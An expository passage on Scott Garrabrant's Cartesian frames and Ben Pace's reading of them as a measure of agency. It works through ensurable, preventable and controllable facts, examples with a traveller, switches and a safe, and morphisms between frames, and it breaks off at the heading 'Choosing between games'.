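# Agency in Cartesian frames, measured by the facts an agent can force to be true

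## What is a Cartesian frame, and how did it become an account of agency?

A Cartesian frame is a table that describes an agent together with its surroundings. Each row is a way the agent can choose to be, each column is a way everything else can be, and each cell is the world that results from that combination. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Californian non-profit that studies the theory of agents), introduced these tables in October 2020 in a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong. He wanted to talk about agents without assuming a natural boundary between an agent and the rest of the world. In December 2021 Ben Pace, who helps run the forum, used the tables to explain having more or less agency in terms of the facts about the world that one can force to be true.

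### Worlds, facts and the table

A possible world is one way things could turn out, complete at a chosen level of detail. For example, a traveller might leave home with an umbrella (u) or without one (n), on a day when it rains (r) or the sun shines (s). If nothing else matters, there are four possible worlds: ur, us, nr and ns. W is the set of all possible worlds. Including other details, such as the umbrella's colour or the traveller's destination, would require a larger W.

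A fact is a set of possible worlds, and it is true when the actual world belongs to the set. The fact that the traveller carries an umbrella is {ur, us}, the fact that it rains is {ur, nr}, and the fact that the traveller gets wet is {nr}, assuming the umbrella works. Four worlds give sixteen such sets, including the empty set (never true), W itself (always true) and some that ordinary language has no word for, such as {ur, ns}, the fact that the traveller carries an umbrella if and only if it rains. One fact implies another exactly when the first set lies inside the second. For example, getting wet implies rain because {nr} lies inside {ur, nr}.

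The traveller's frame, which is also the first worked example in Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), looks like this:

| | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| **u (umbrella)** | ur | us |
| **n (none)** | nr | ns |

A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of environment states, and the dot is a function from A × E to W that maps an option a and an environment state e to a world a·e. Here A = {u, n}, E = {r, s} and, for instance, u·r = ur. The definition has no other conditions, so the same world can appear in several cells, some worlds in W may appear in none, and A and E can differ in size.

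Garrabrant describes the options, or rows, as ways the agent can choose to be, and expressly avoids calling them actions or outputs. If the traveller looks out of the window before leaving, the table has four rows instead of two: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only in rain, and take it only in sunshine. Garrabrant doesn't treat any of these as more basic than the others. Most people would call the first two the real options and the other two policies built from them, but one can equally start with "match the weather" and "defy the weather" and build "always take it" from those (match if it rains, defy if it shines). A row can also stand for a single moment or for everything an agent chooses in a calendar year, because a frame has no built-in notion of time.

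The level of detail can change while the rows and columns stay put. Suppose the only thing of interest is whether the traveller ends up wet. A function that sends nr to "wet" and the other three worlds to "dry" turns the first table into this one:

| | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| **u (umbrella)** | dry | dry |
| **n (none)** | wet | dry |

Garrabrant allows any such function from a detailed set of worlds to a coarser one, and applies it to each cell of the table. He has large jumps in mind, such as from describing every particle in the universe to describing companies or people. In the first table, every pair of choices led to its own world, so the table was little more than a record of who chose what. In the coarser table, every cell in the top row is "dry", so a traveller with the umbrella gets the same result whatever the weather. Most of what the theory offers about power depends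 on patterns like this.

### The picture Garrabrant wanted to replace

Theories of rational choice usually assume a boundary between the agent and its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of the problems this causes, illustrates the assumption with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game.

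The best-known formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI and its environment take turns, with AIXI sending an action and the environment returning an observation and a reward. AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could generate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". Garrabrant later called the general scheme, with its fixed input and output channels, the cybernetic agent model.

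Real agents are more like Alexei's counterpart, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined channels, is smaller than her environment, is made of the same stuff as it, and can reason about and alter herself. This makes it hard to say what Emmy *could* do. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Suppose it knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. The usual way to work out what it would get by taking the five is to compute a conditional probability, dividing the probability that it takes the five and gets a given sum by the probability that it takes the five. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about the world, and if she already knows that fact, she seems to have no alternatives to consider.

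Copies of an agent raise a different problem. Suppose a second Emmy runs the same code after the same experiences, and each of the two must cooperate (C) or defect (D). Demski and Garrabrant observe that whether Emmy chooses for herself alone or for both depends on where she draws the boundary around "herself". Each boundary gives a different frame, which is a table over the same four worlds, CC, CD, DC and DD. If the boundary encloses one Emmy, the table has two rows and two columns and contains all four worlds. If it encloses both, the table has two rows and one column and contains only CC and DD. The fixed-channel model requires choosing a boundary before any analysis can start. With frames, we can write down both tables and compare them, although the definition of a frame doesn't settle which one Emmy ought to use.

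### Why "frame", and why "Cartesian"

Garrabrant keeps the division into agent and environment, but treats it as a conceptual way of dividing a world that has no such division in it, hence "frame". The traveller's four worlds fit several other tables equally well, and all of them are mathematically valid. Swapping rows and columns puts the weather in the agent's place, and Garrabrant calls this the dual of the original frame. Putting everything on the environment's side gives one row with four columns, the standpoint of a powerless bystander. Putting everything on the agent's side gives four rows with one column, the standpoint of someone who picks the weather as well as the umbrella.

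"Cartesian" refers both to Descartes, who held that the soul is separate from the material world, much as AIXI is separate from its environment, and to the Cartesian product A × E, the set of all pairs of an option and an environment state. Garrabrant also compares the term "frame" to its use in linear algebra, though only as an analogy. There, a frame is a looser kind of coordinate system that allows redundancy, as a table does when several pairs lead to the same world.

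Garrabrant hoped for a theory that derives inputs, outputs and time instead of assuming them. When a person speaks, for example, the output could be the movement of the mouth or the words, and an agent model with a fixed output channel has to specify which. He suggests asking instead which facts the agent can settle one way or the other. Whether the mouth moves is one such fact, and whether someone hears the words may be another, so no one has to decide where the output ends.

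In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk on 25 October, Garrabrant (2020) lists three conceptual sources: Hutter's agent model, Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and game theory. The motivation, to give a general account of agents, comes from Hutter. Pearl infers a diagram of what causes what from the joint probabilities of many variables. Garrabrant wants to do something similar with tables, but unlike Pearl, he doesn't assume that the world is already divided into variables.

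The tables themselves come from game theory, and the ultimatum game is his example. One player offers the other 6 or 3 out of a total of 12, and the second player accepts or refuses; after a refusal both get nothing. With the second player's policies as rows, and the first player's share written first in each cell, the table is:

| | offer 6 | offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **accept either** | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
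| **accept only 6** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **accept only 3** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **refuse both** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Even without the labels, there are still signs in the table that the second player moves after seeing the offer. Each column contains two different outcomes, and the four rows cover every combination of them, as one would expect if the player can respond to each offer separately. Garrabrant describes much of his project as this sort of inference, working out who could know what, and when, from a table with no mention of time or knowledge.

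### Options without wants

The cells of a Cartesian frame hold worlds, rather than the payoffs they would hold in a game, and the frame doesn't include preferences among those worlds. A burglar and a locksmith with the same tools in front of the same door therefore have the same frame. Garrabrant assumes that an agent can freely choose among its options and studies what follows about those options. He says he is not describing what the agent does or should do. Preferences can be added later, with one function that scores worlds for the agent and another that scores them for the environment. Replacing each world with its two scores gives the payoff table of an ordinary game, although Garrabrant admits it is a bit odd to credit the environment with preferences.

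Leaving out what the agent *will* do also helps with the five-and-ten problem. The rows of a frame carry no probabilities, so the five-dollar row stays in the table, with its entry filled in, even if the agent is certain not to choose it. But this avoids the difficulty more than it solves it, because whoever fills in that entry must already have settled the hard question of what would happen if the agent did what it certainly won't do. The theory also assumes that the agent can choose freely among the rows, without explaining how a piece of the physical world can choose anything. Nor does it offer a test for whether something is an agent, since one can draw up a table for the weather as easily as for the traveller. A frame can at best show how much an agent could do, once someone has decided to treat it as an agent and has drawn the boundary around it.

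### From the posts to Pace's review

The twelve posts appeared between 22 October and 11 November 2020. Garrabrant had been developing the ideas for about a year, and he hoped that other researchers would come to use Cartesian frames as readily as the cybernetic model. Mathematicians already knew the objects as Chu spaces, after Po-Hsiang Chu, who worked out their details as a student of Michael Barr in the 1970s. Garrabrant gave them a new name because reading them as tables of choices raises different mathematical questions.

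*Cartesian Frames* (2021), the academic version with the same title as the talk, followed on 22 September 2021. Garrabrant wrote it with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild. Garrabrant (2021) explained in a short notice two days later that Herrmann and Lopez-Wild had rewritten the material for philosophers. The abstract presents the theory as a calculus of sets of acts, covering how they change with the level of description and how the acts of several agents combine when the agents work together. The hoped-for applications are in decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence. The basic assumption of free choice is unchanged.

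Pace wrote for a different purpose, LessWrong's review of its 2020 posts, in which users argued for the ones that had lasted. On 27 December 2021, he posted his assessment as a comment on *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. He said he had read the mathematics several times without getting the point, and understood it only after some examples and reflection. He praised the formal work, but endorsed the post mainly because it captured something that he found philosophically important and that had changed how he looked at his own life. He described this in a few sentences, which contain three claims.

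1. Agency comes in amounts, and its measure is the facts about the world that one can force to be true.
2. The more a person approaches the world by stating what is going to happen as something unchangeable, the smaller that person's agency becomes. The more a person treats constraints as things to fight and change, the greater it becomes.
3. A person who cannot imagine a fact being false has no agency over it. This extends to the claims of logic and mathematics.

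The first has a clear basis in Garrabrant's text. He replaces outputs with facts that an agent can force, and defines a fact as ensurable if the agent has at least one row where it holds in every world. In the coarser umbrella table, "dry" is ensurable because it holds in every world in the top row. Pace adds the idea of an amount, which could differ between agents or for one person at two times.

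Pace adds the second and third claims, which do not appear in Garrabrant's text. This is easy to miss because Pace moves from one claim to the next as if each followed from the mathematics. A frame consists of options, environment states and a function. It does not represent what the agent says about its situation, its attitude towards a constraint, or the limits of its imagination. A traveller who announces "I am going to get soaked today" differs in attitude from one who goes looking for an umbrella, but one would still have to explain how a frame could represent that difference.

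The one opening for such an explanation is that Garrabrant allows the set of environment states to represent the agent's uncertainty about which game it is playing. A change of mind can add or remove columns if they are possibilities as the agent sees them, but not if they are ways the surroundings could really be. Pace does not say which he means, and whether the second claim is true may well depend on the reading.

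Pace supports the extension to logic and mathematics only with a parenthetical remark connecting it to decision theory and to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The connection to decision theory is real. In a variant of the five-and-ten problem, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it proves that taking the ten would bring it nothing, so it takes the five. The conditional it proved is true only because the agent never takes the ten, since any such conditional is true when its "if" part is false. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent of this sort sometimes has to reason about logically impossible options, but such reasoning falls short of having power over logic.

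## Which facts can an agent force to be true?

Pace measures agency by the facts a person can force to be true, and Garrabrant's theory gives "force" an exact meaning. An agent forces a fact by choosing a table row in which the fact holds in every cell, so the fact is true whatever the environment does. Garrabrant uses this idea to define three properties of facts. These properties give different results for how much some agents can do, so the meaning of Pace's measure depends on which property is used.

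### One row for all columns

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame over W, and let S be a fact. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines the three properties like this:

- S is ensurable if at least one row lies entirely inside S.
- S is preventable if at least one row lies entirely outside S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

In symbols, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Write Ensure(C) and Prevent(C) for the sets of ensurable and preventable facts. Then:

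S belongs to Ensure(C) exactly when ∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E (a·e ∈ S).

S belongs to Prevent(C) exactly when ∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E (a·e ∉ S).

The set of controllable facts, Ctrl(C), contains whatever these two sets share.

An agent prevents a fact by ensuring its negation, so a fact is controllable exactly when the agent can ensure it and can also ensure its negation. The agent normally needs a different row for each.

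A fact is ensurable if there is a row such that for every column the fact is true, and the order of "there is a row" and "for every column" matters. Take the traveller who must decide about the umbrella without knowing the weather, and the fact {ur, ns}, that the traveller carries an umbrella if and only if it rains. Carrying the umbrella makes this true in rain, and leaving it behind makes it true in sunshine, but no single row makes it true in both columns, so it isn't ensurable. With the order reversed ("for every column there is a row"), it would count as ensurable, even though the traveller could make it true only by guessing the weather correctly. Under Garrabrant's order, an ensurable fact is one the agent can guarantee without knowing which column is the actual one.

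Garrabrant (2020) points out in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that if the agent can ensure a fact S, then the environment, treated as an agent, cannot prevent it. Otherwise, some row would lie entirely inside S and some column entirely outside it. Every row crosses every column, so the world in the cell where these two cross would have to be both in S and not in S.

The converse fails. No row lies inside {ur, ns}, but no column lies outside it either, because the rain column contains ur and the sun column contains ns. Neither the agent nor the environment can alone determine whether the umbrella matches the weather.

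### Three travellers

The blind traveller's table has the rows {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. Of the sixteen facts, seven are ensurable. Two are the rows themselves, carrying the umbrella and not carrying it. Four more come from adding one world to a row, and the last is W. One of the four is {ur, us, ns}, the fact that the traveller stays dry. The negations of the seven ensurable facts are the seven preventable facts. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are on both lists, so the blind traveller controls only whether to carry an umbrella.

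Staying dry is not controllable. The traveller can ensure it by taking the umbrella but cannot prevent it, because a traveller without an umbrella still stays dry on a sunny day. Four facts are neither ensurable nor preventable: that it rains, that the sun shines, that the umbrella matches the weather, and that it fails to match.

Now let the traveller look out of the window first. There are two more rows:

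| | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella only in rain** | ur | ns |
| **umbrella only in sun** | nr | us |

The new rows make {ur, ns} and {nr, us} ensurable. Each is the negation of the other, so both are also controllable, and the totals rise to nine ensurable facts and four controllable ones. The traveller can now guarantee a match with the weather, which used to take luck. The order of "there is" and "for every" no longer matters for this traveller, because there is a row for every way of assigning an umbrella choice to each kind of weather, so a single row can combine the right choice for rain with the right choice for sunshine.

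The traveller who looks at the weather still can neither ensure nor prevent rain. This traveller does meet Garrabrant's formal definition of observing whether it rains. Staying dry remains ensurable but not controllable.

Garrabrant's third table adds a column m in which a meteor hits the earth before the traveller is born. Nobody is there to carry an umbrella, so the result is one new world, also called m, whichever row one looks at:

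| | r (rain) | s (sun) | m (meteor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us | m |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | m |
| **umbrella only in rain** | ur | ns | m |
| **umbrella only in sun** | nr | us | m |

With five worlds there are thirty-two facts. Every row contains m, so every ensurable fact must contain m and every preventable fact must exclude it. No fact can be both ensurable and preventable, so the traveller controls none of them.

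The traveller can still ensure nine facts, which the slides for Garrabrant's talk, *Cartesian Frames*, list in full. They are the nine from the table without the meteor, each with m added. For example, the traveller could ensure carrying an umbrella before, but can now only ensure carrying one unless the meteor strikes. Carrying an umbrella without that proviso is preventable but not ensurable. The fact that the traveller is ever born, {ur, us, nr, ns}, is neither ensurable nor preventable.

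### A quick test for control

In the meteor example, the agent loses control because its rows share a world, not because of the disaster itself or because the agent is never born. An agent controls something exactly when two of its rows have no world in common. If S is controllable, one row lies inside S and another lies outside it, so the two cannot overlap. Conversely, if two rows don't overlap, the set of worlds in one of them is a fact that the agent can ensure with that row and prevent with the other.

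Suppose the meteor strikes an hour after the traveller has left home. If W is detailed enough to record the umbrella, there are two meteor worlds, one with an umbrella and one without. The rows "umbrella" and "no umbrella" no longer overlap, so carrying an umbrella is controllable again, although the disaster is just as bad. If we merge the two meteor worlds into one because the umbrella no longer matters, the control disappears. So whether an agent controls anything can depend on how finely W divides the possibilities.

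An agent can lack control even when no disaster is possible. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, introduces the definitions with a deliberately unnatural agent, the atmosphere, which either traps sunlight or doesn't. In its environment, the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does, and cool if neither does. Trapping sunlight makes the world hot or neutral, so "neutral or warmer" is ensurable. Not trapping it makes the world neutral or cool, so "hot" is preventable. But the atmosphere controls nothing, because the world can be neutral whether or not it traps sunlight.

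### The bystander and the agent with full control

Two more tables over the traveller's original four worlds show the extremes. The powerless bystander has a single row that contains all four worlds. W is the only fact that contains the whole row, so W is the only ensurable fact, the empty set is the only preventable fact, and no fact is controllable.

The agent who picks the weather along with the umbrella has four rows, each containing a single world. The agent can ensure any fact with at least one world in it, which is fifteen of the sixteen, and can prevent any fact except W. That makes fourteen controllable facts, all but the empty set and W. (*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives too short a list of preventable facts for this table, only the single worlds and the empty set, but it has the controllable facts right.)

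| Frame | Rows | Columns | Facts in all | Ensurable | Preventable | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind traveller | 2 | 2 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Traveller who looks first | 4 | 2 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| The same, with the meteor | 4 | 3 | 32 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Bystander | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full control | 4 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

The ensurable and preventable columns always agree, because negation pairs each ensurable fact with a preventable one.

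### Weaker facts, more rows, fewer columns

If an agent can ensure a fact, it can ensure any weaker fact. If S is ensurable and S lies inside T, then T is ensurable, because a row that lies inside S also lies inside T. Garrabrant's example is that an agent who can ensure that mammoths exist can also ensure that mammoths or cave bears exist. It is therefore enough to list the smallest ensurable facts, since the rest follow from them. For the blind traveller, all seven ensurable facts follow from the two rows.

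By contrast, an agent that can prevent a fact can also prevent any stronger fact. A traveller who can prevent carrying an umbrella can prevent carrying one in the rain. A controllable fact may stop being controllable when it is weakened or strengthened. For example, the blind traveller controls {ur, us}, carrying an umbrella, but cannot prevent the weaker fact {ur, us, ns}, staying dry, or ensure the stronger fact {ur}, carrying an umbrella in the rain.

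An agent that can ensure each of two facts may be unable to ensure both together. The blind traveller can ensure carrying the umbrella and can ensure not carrying it, but not both at once. The same can happen with compatible facts. "The traveller carries an umbrella" and "the traveller has no umbrella or it rains" are both ensurable, and both are true in the world ur. But the traveller has to choose the umbrella row to ensure the first and the other row to ensure the second. No row guarantees both, because that would mean guaranteeing rain. The agent chooses only one row, and can ensure only the facts which that row guarantees. A reader who assumes that all the ensurable facts can be ensured together will overestimate what the agent can do.

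Adding a row to the table or removing a column from it never takes a fact off the ensurable list. A new row leaves the old rows unchanged, and a row that lay inside S still does after losing a cell. The same reasoning applies to preventable facts, and therefore to controllable ones. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* states the result for controllable facts and calls the proof trivial.

The two lists need not grow, and one can grow without the other. If the blind traveller gets one extra row, "umbrella only in rain", the ensurable facts go from seven to eight, with the addition of matching the weather. The controllable facts stay at two because the traveller still can't guarantee a mismatch. Adding "umbrella only in sun" as well raises the totals to nine and four. No sensible traveller would use that last row, but it makes a mismatch ensurable, so the traveller now controls whether the umbrella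 matches the weather.

Garrabrant removes the meteor column by having the agent assume that no meteor strikes, which brings the number of controllable facts from zero back to four. The rule holds even if every column is removed and at least one row remains. Each row then has no cells, so none can fall outside a fact, and the agent counts as controlling every fact, including the empty one that is never true. This isn't power in the ordinary sense, and Garrabrant treats it as a degenerate case. But it is a reason to ask what justified removing columns whenever an agent's control grows as a result.

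### Facts in place of outputs

With these definitions, one can work out Garrabrant's example of the speaker, whose output could be either the movement of the mouth or the words. Suppose the speaker either speaks or keeps silent, in a room that is either quiet or noisy:

| | quiet room | noisy room |
|---|---|---|
| **speak** | heard | unheard |
| **keep silent** | silence | silence |

The fact that the mouth moves is the set {heard, unheard}. One row lies inside this set and the other outside, so the fact is controllable. The fact that someone hears the words is the set {heard}. The speaker can prevent it by keeping silent but cannot ensure it, because the room may be noisy. Removing the noisy column makes this fact controllable too. Both facts are of the same kind, and whether the speaker can force them depends on what else could happen.

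Standard models separate an agent's immediate motor outputs from everything else it can bring about. Ensurable facts are not divided this way, because anything that follows logically from a forced fact is also forced. A later effect also counts if it occurs in every cell of some row, but a likely effect that fails in one column does not.

The academic version of the theory, *Cartesian Frames*, cites a similar definition of acts by Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who developed a standard account of rational decision. In 1965 he defined an act as a proposition that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". A proposition in this sense is a set of possible worlds, so Jeffrey's acts are close to ensurable facts. "If he pleases" perhaps suggests that the agent could also decline, which would bring Jeffrey's acts nearer to controllable facts.

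The fit is not perfect, though, since the academic version itself applies the word "act" to the rows. A row does determine a fact, namely the set of worlds it contains, and this is the strongest fact the agent can force by choosing it. But a row also records which world goes with which column, and the fact leaves that out. Describe the blind traveller's results only as "match" or "mismatch" between umbrella and weather:

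| | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | match | mismatch |
| **no umbrella** | mismatch | match |

Both rows contain the same two worlds, so the only fact the traveller can ensure is that the result is one or the other. Measured by forced facts, the traveller has no more agency than a bystander, yet the choice changes the result in both columns. If agency is the power to force facts, as Pace has it, then an agent whose choice always changes the result can still have no agency, as long as the agent doesn't know which result each option will produce.

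### Facts that were going to be true anyway

A fact is inevitable if it holds in every cell of the table. W is always inevitable, and smaller facts can be too. Suppose the blind traveller lives in a desert where it never rains, so the table has only the sun column. Its worlds are us and ns, and "the sun shines" holds in both. By the definition, the traveller can therefore ensure that the sun shines by choosing either row.

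The definition requires only that some row guarantee the fact, and every row guarantees an inevitable fact. This differs from ordinary speech, where "force" suggests that the agent makes a difference. Here the sun shines whatever the traveller does. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes one exception in a footnote. An agent with no rows can't ensure even an inevitable fact, because it has no options to ensure it with.

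Controllability excludes these cases. If the table has at least one column, an inevitable fact is not preventable, because it holds in every cell and no row can lie outside it. So sunshine is ensurable for the desert traveller but not controllable, and the bystander, whose only ensurable fact is inevitable, controls nothing.

### From ensurable to controllable

In a comment on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant recalled that the theory's first versions dealt only with ensurable facts, and that controllable facts were added and became the focus much later. He was responding to an error that a reader, Ramana Kumar, had found in the post.

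The error concerned an agent who can choose which of two games to play. Leaving aside a degenerate case, such an agent can ensure whatever is ensurable in at least one of the games. Garrabrant had claimed the same for controllable facts, and Kumar answered with two small tables. Put in terms of a lamp, they look like this:

| Game 1 | column a | column b |
|---|---|---|
| **row a** | off | on |
| **row b** | on | on |

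| Game 2 | column a | column b |
|---|---|---|
| **row a** | on | off |
| **row b** | off | off |

In game 1 the agent can ensure that the lamp is on but not that it is off. In game 2 it can ensure that the lamp is off but not that it is on, so it controls the lamp in neither game. But an agent who may choose between the games can pick game 1 to have the lamp on and game 2 to have it off, so it controls the lamp. Garrabrant agreed and withdrew the claim. When the environment picks the game, the simple rule holds for both properties. The agent can ensure exactly what it could ensure in both games, and the same is true of what it can control.

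So one can work out what a combined agent controls from what its parts can ensure, but not from what they control. The method is to combine the parts' lists of ensurable facts and look for facts that appear along with their negations. An agent's ensurable facts determine which facts it controls, but not the reverse. For example, the bystander and the traveller threatened by the meteor both control nothing, but the bystander can ensure only one trivial fact, while the traveller can ensure nine, eight of which are not inevitable.

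Garrabrant accepts that the meteor result is counterintuitive, since an agent that might not exist has no outputs. He says one could instead define outputs as the ensurable facts, or as the ensurable and preventable facts together. He prefers controllable facts because removing the meteor column by assumption restores the agent's control, and because they have other convenient properties. For example, no fact can be both controllable and observable if the table has a column, whereas the corresponding result for ensurable facts needs an exception for inevitable ones.

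Requiring facts to be controllable seems too strict for Pace's purposes. A person who can make sure of staying dry has a power worth having, even if they can't also guarantee getting soaked, and any realistic table for a human life has columns in which the person was never there to choose. If the only objection to ensurable facts is that they include inevitable ones, it would be enough to exclude those. That would leave the facts that the agent can guarantee with one row and that could turn out false under another. Garrabrant does not single out this class, but it is closer than the controllable facts to what Pace's phrase "force to be true" ordinarily means.

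## When does one agent have more agency than another?

A natural way to compare two agents using Pace's measure is by the facts each can ensure. Agent D has at least as much agency as agent C if D can ensure every fact that C can (in symbols, Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D)). Both frames must use the same W, because otherwise they concern different facts.

Comparing agents by their controllable facts would work less well, because the traveller threatened by the meteor would then count as having no more agency than a bystander.

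The facts that are ensurable but not inevitable came closest to the ordinary sense of "force", but they are a poor way to compare agents. Suppose the blind traveller moves to the desert where it never rains. Before the move, the traveller could ensure staying dry by taking the umbrella, and might have got wet without it. In the desert, staying dry is inevitable, so it no longer counts among these facts, although the traveller is no worse off. It is still ensurable, so it is safer to compare agents by all the facts they can ensure, including the inevitable ones.

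### Two people and two switches

Ann and Bo each set one switch, up (u) or down (d). There are four worlds, uu, ud, du and dd, with Ann's switch first. Bo's setting belongs to Ann's environment, and Ann's setting to Bo's:

| Ann | Bo up | Bo down |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | uu | ud |
| **down** | du | dd |

| Bo | Ann up | Ann down |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | uu | du |
| **down** | ud | dd |

Only Ann can ensure {uu, ud}, the fact that her switch is up, and only Bo can ensure {uu, du}, the fact that his switch is up. Each can ensure seven facts. Five of these are on both lists (W and the four facts that contain three worlds), but neither list contains the other.

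So this comparison only partly orders agents. It doesn't rank Ann above Bo or Bo above Ann, and it doesn't make them equal, since each can do something the other can't. Calling them equal because both lists have seven entries would mean measuring agency by the number of facts, which needs its own defence.

### Morphisms

Garrabrant compares agents in a stricter way, by asking whether one agent can stand in for another. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that for every a in A and every f in F:

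a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

The function g maps each option a of C's agent to an option with which D's agent can imitate it. The function h goes in the opposite direction, mapping each environment state f that D's agent might face to one that C's agent might have faced. The equation requires that imitating a against f lead to exactly the same world as choosing a against h(f). So whatever happens to D's agent while it imitates a could also have happened to C's agent when it chose a. The slides for Garrabrant's talk, *Cartesian Frames*, interpret a morphism from C to D as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

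The academic version of the theory, also called *Cartesian Frames*, illustrates this with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. The worlds are numbers for how much she likes the result. By the sea she gets a fine view in sunshine, no view under cloud, and no view and a late arrival in rain. The highway is always fast. Then she discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway, has a nice view and doesn't depend on the weather. With the new road in the last row, her table is:

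| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from the table without the last row to the full table that sends each old road and each kind of weather to itself. The equation holds because the old cells haven't changed. There is no morphism in the other direction, because imitating the country road requires a 6 and the smaller table has none.

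If W is {1, 5, 6, 7}, there are sixteen facts. Before she discovered the new road, she could ensure the eight facts that contain 5, but she controlled none, because both roads she knew might lead to world 5. Now she can ensure the twelve facts that contain 5 or 6, and she controls the eight that contain exactly one of them.

Extra rows are the simplest source of morphisms, and missing columns are another. If D is C with some columns removed, g leaves every option as it is and h sends each remaining column to itself. But a morphism can also lead from a table with many rows to a table with few. In the comments on Garrabrant's post about controllable facts, Rob Bensinger tried to list every frame with a morphism to a two-by-two table like Ann's. He included the table with rows and columns swapped, which would have made Bo no stronger than Ann. Garrabrant pointed out that the swapped table has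 ensurable facts that the original lacks. He added that one can duplicate a row and then attach new columns, which gives infinitely many further frames. With Ann's worlds, his example looks like this:

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **row 1** | uu | ud | du |
| **row 2** | uu | ud | dd |
| **row 3** | du | dd | uu |

Ann can imitate rows 1 and 2 with "up" and row 3 with "down", so this agent is no stronger than she is. The number of options is a poor guide to strength, since this agent has more options than Ann (three to her two) but can ensure fewer facts (four to her seven).

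### A stronger agent can ensure at least as much

If there is a morphism from C to D, then D can ensure every fact that C can ensure. Suppose C ensures S by choosing a, so that a · e is in S for every e in E. Then D can ensure S by choosing g(a), because for every state f it might face, g(a) ⋆ f equals a · h(f), which is in S since h(f) is in E.

The same holds for control, since D can ensure both S and its negation whenever C can.

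Garrabrant proves the result differently, by redefining ensurable facts. Consider a bystander who has only one option and is promised that the actual world will be in S. This bystander's table has a single row, which lists the worlds of S. A morphism from this table to C picks out one of C's rows, and the equation requires every cell of that row to hold a world in S. So an agent can ensure S exactly when it is at least as strong as this bystander. Morphisms can be chained, so if C is at least as strong as the bystander and D is at least as strong as C, then D is at least as strong as the bystander and can ensure S.

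### The same facts without a morphism

The converse is false. Two agents can have exactly the same ensurable facts without either being able to stand in for the other. Suppose Cleo sets one switch by hand, and hidden wiring sets the second. The wiring either copies her setting or reverses it, and she doesn't know which. With her own switch written first, her table is:

| Cleo | wiring copies | wiring reverses |
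|---|---|---|
| **up** | uu | ud |
| **down** | dd | du |

Her rows contain the same worlds as Ann's, {uu, ud} and {du, dd}, so she and Ann can ensure the same seven facts and control the same two.

Suppose there were a morphism from Ann's frame to Cleo's. Ann's "up" row contains only uu and ud, so Cleo could imitate it only with "up". For the same reason, she could imitate Ann's "down" only with "down". Cleo's first column has uu above dd, so h would have to send it to a column of Ann's table that also has uu above dd. No such column exists, because Ann's columns have uu above du and ud above dd. The same argument rules out a morphism from Cleo's frame to Ann's, since Cleo has no column with uu above du.

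Each ensurable fact depends on the contents of one row, so a list of these facts leaves out how the rows line up, and therefore what would have happened in the same environment state if the agent had chosen differently. A different choice by Ann would have changed only her own switch, while a different choice by Cleo would have changed both. Cleo's choice always affects the second switch, but she can't force it into either position because she doesn't know how the wiring works.

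This matters once they learn something. If Cleo learns that the wiring copies her setting, she controls the second switch. If Ann learns that Bo's switch is up, she still can't control it, but she can now control whether the two switches match. Cleo can't control whether hers match, because the wiring determines that. On Pace's view that agency consists only of the facts one can force, Ann and Cleo have the same agency. Under Garrabrant's ordering, neither is at least as strong as the other.

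Even the stricter ordering misses a kind of power that people care about. A bank clerk and a manager each hold a key to a safe, which opens only if both turn their keys:

| Clerk | manager turns | manager doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **turn** | open | shut |
| **don't turn** | shut | shut |

Someone standing in front of a safe that nobody can open has a table with one cell, "shut". The clerk can imitate this person by not turning the key, which gives a morphism in one direction. If the manager doesn't turn a key, the safe stays shut whatever the clerk does, so a morphism in the other direction can send the one-cell table's single column to the column where the manager doesn't turn. Since there are morphisms both ways, the two are equally strong in the ordering. Yet most people would say that the clerk has some power over the safe, because the clerk can open it with the manager's help. Neither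 ensurable facts nor morphisms measure that power.

### Choosing between games

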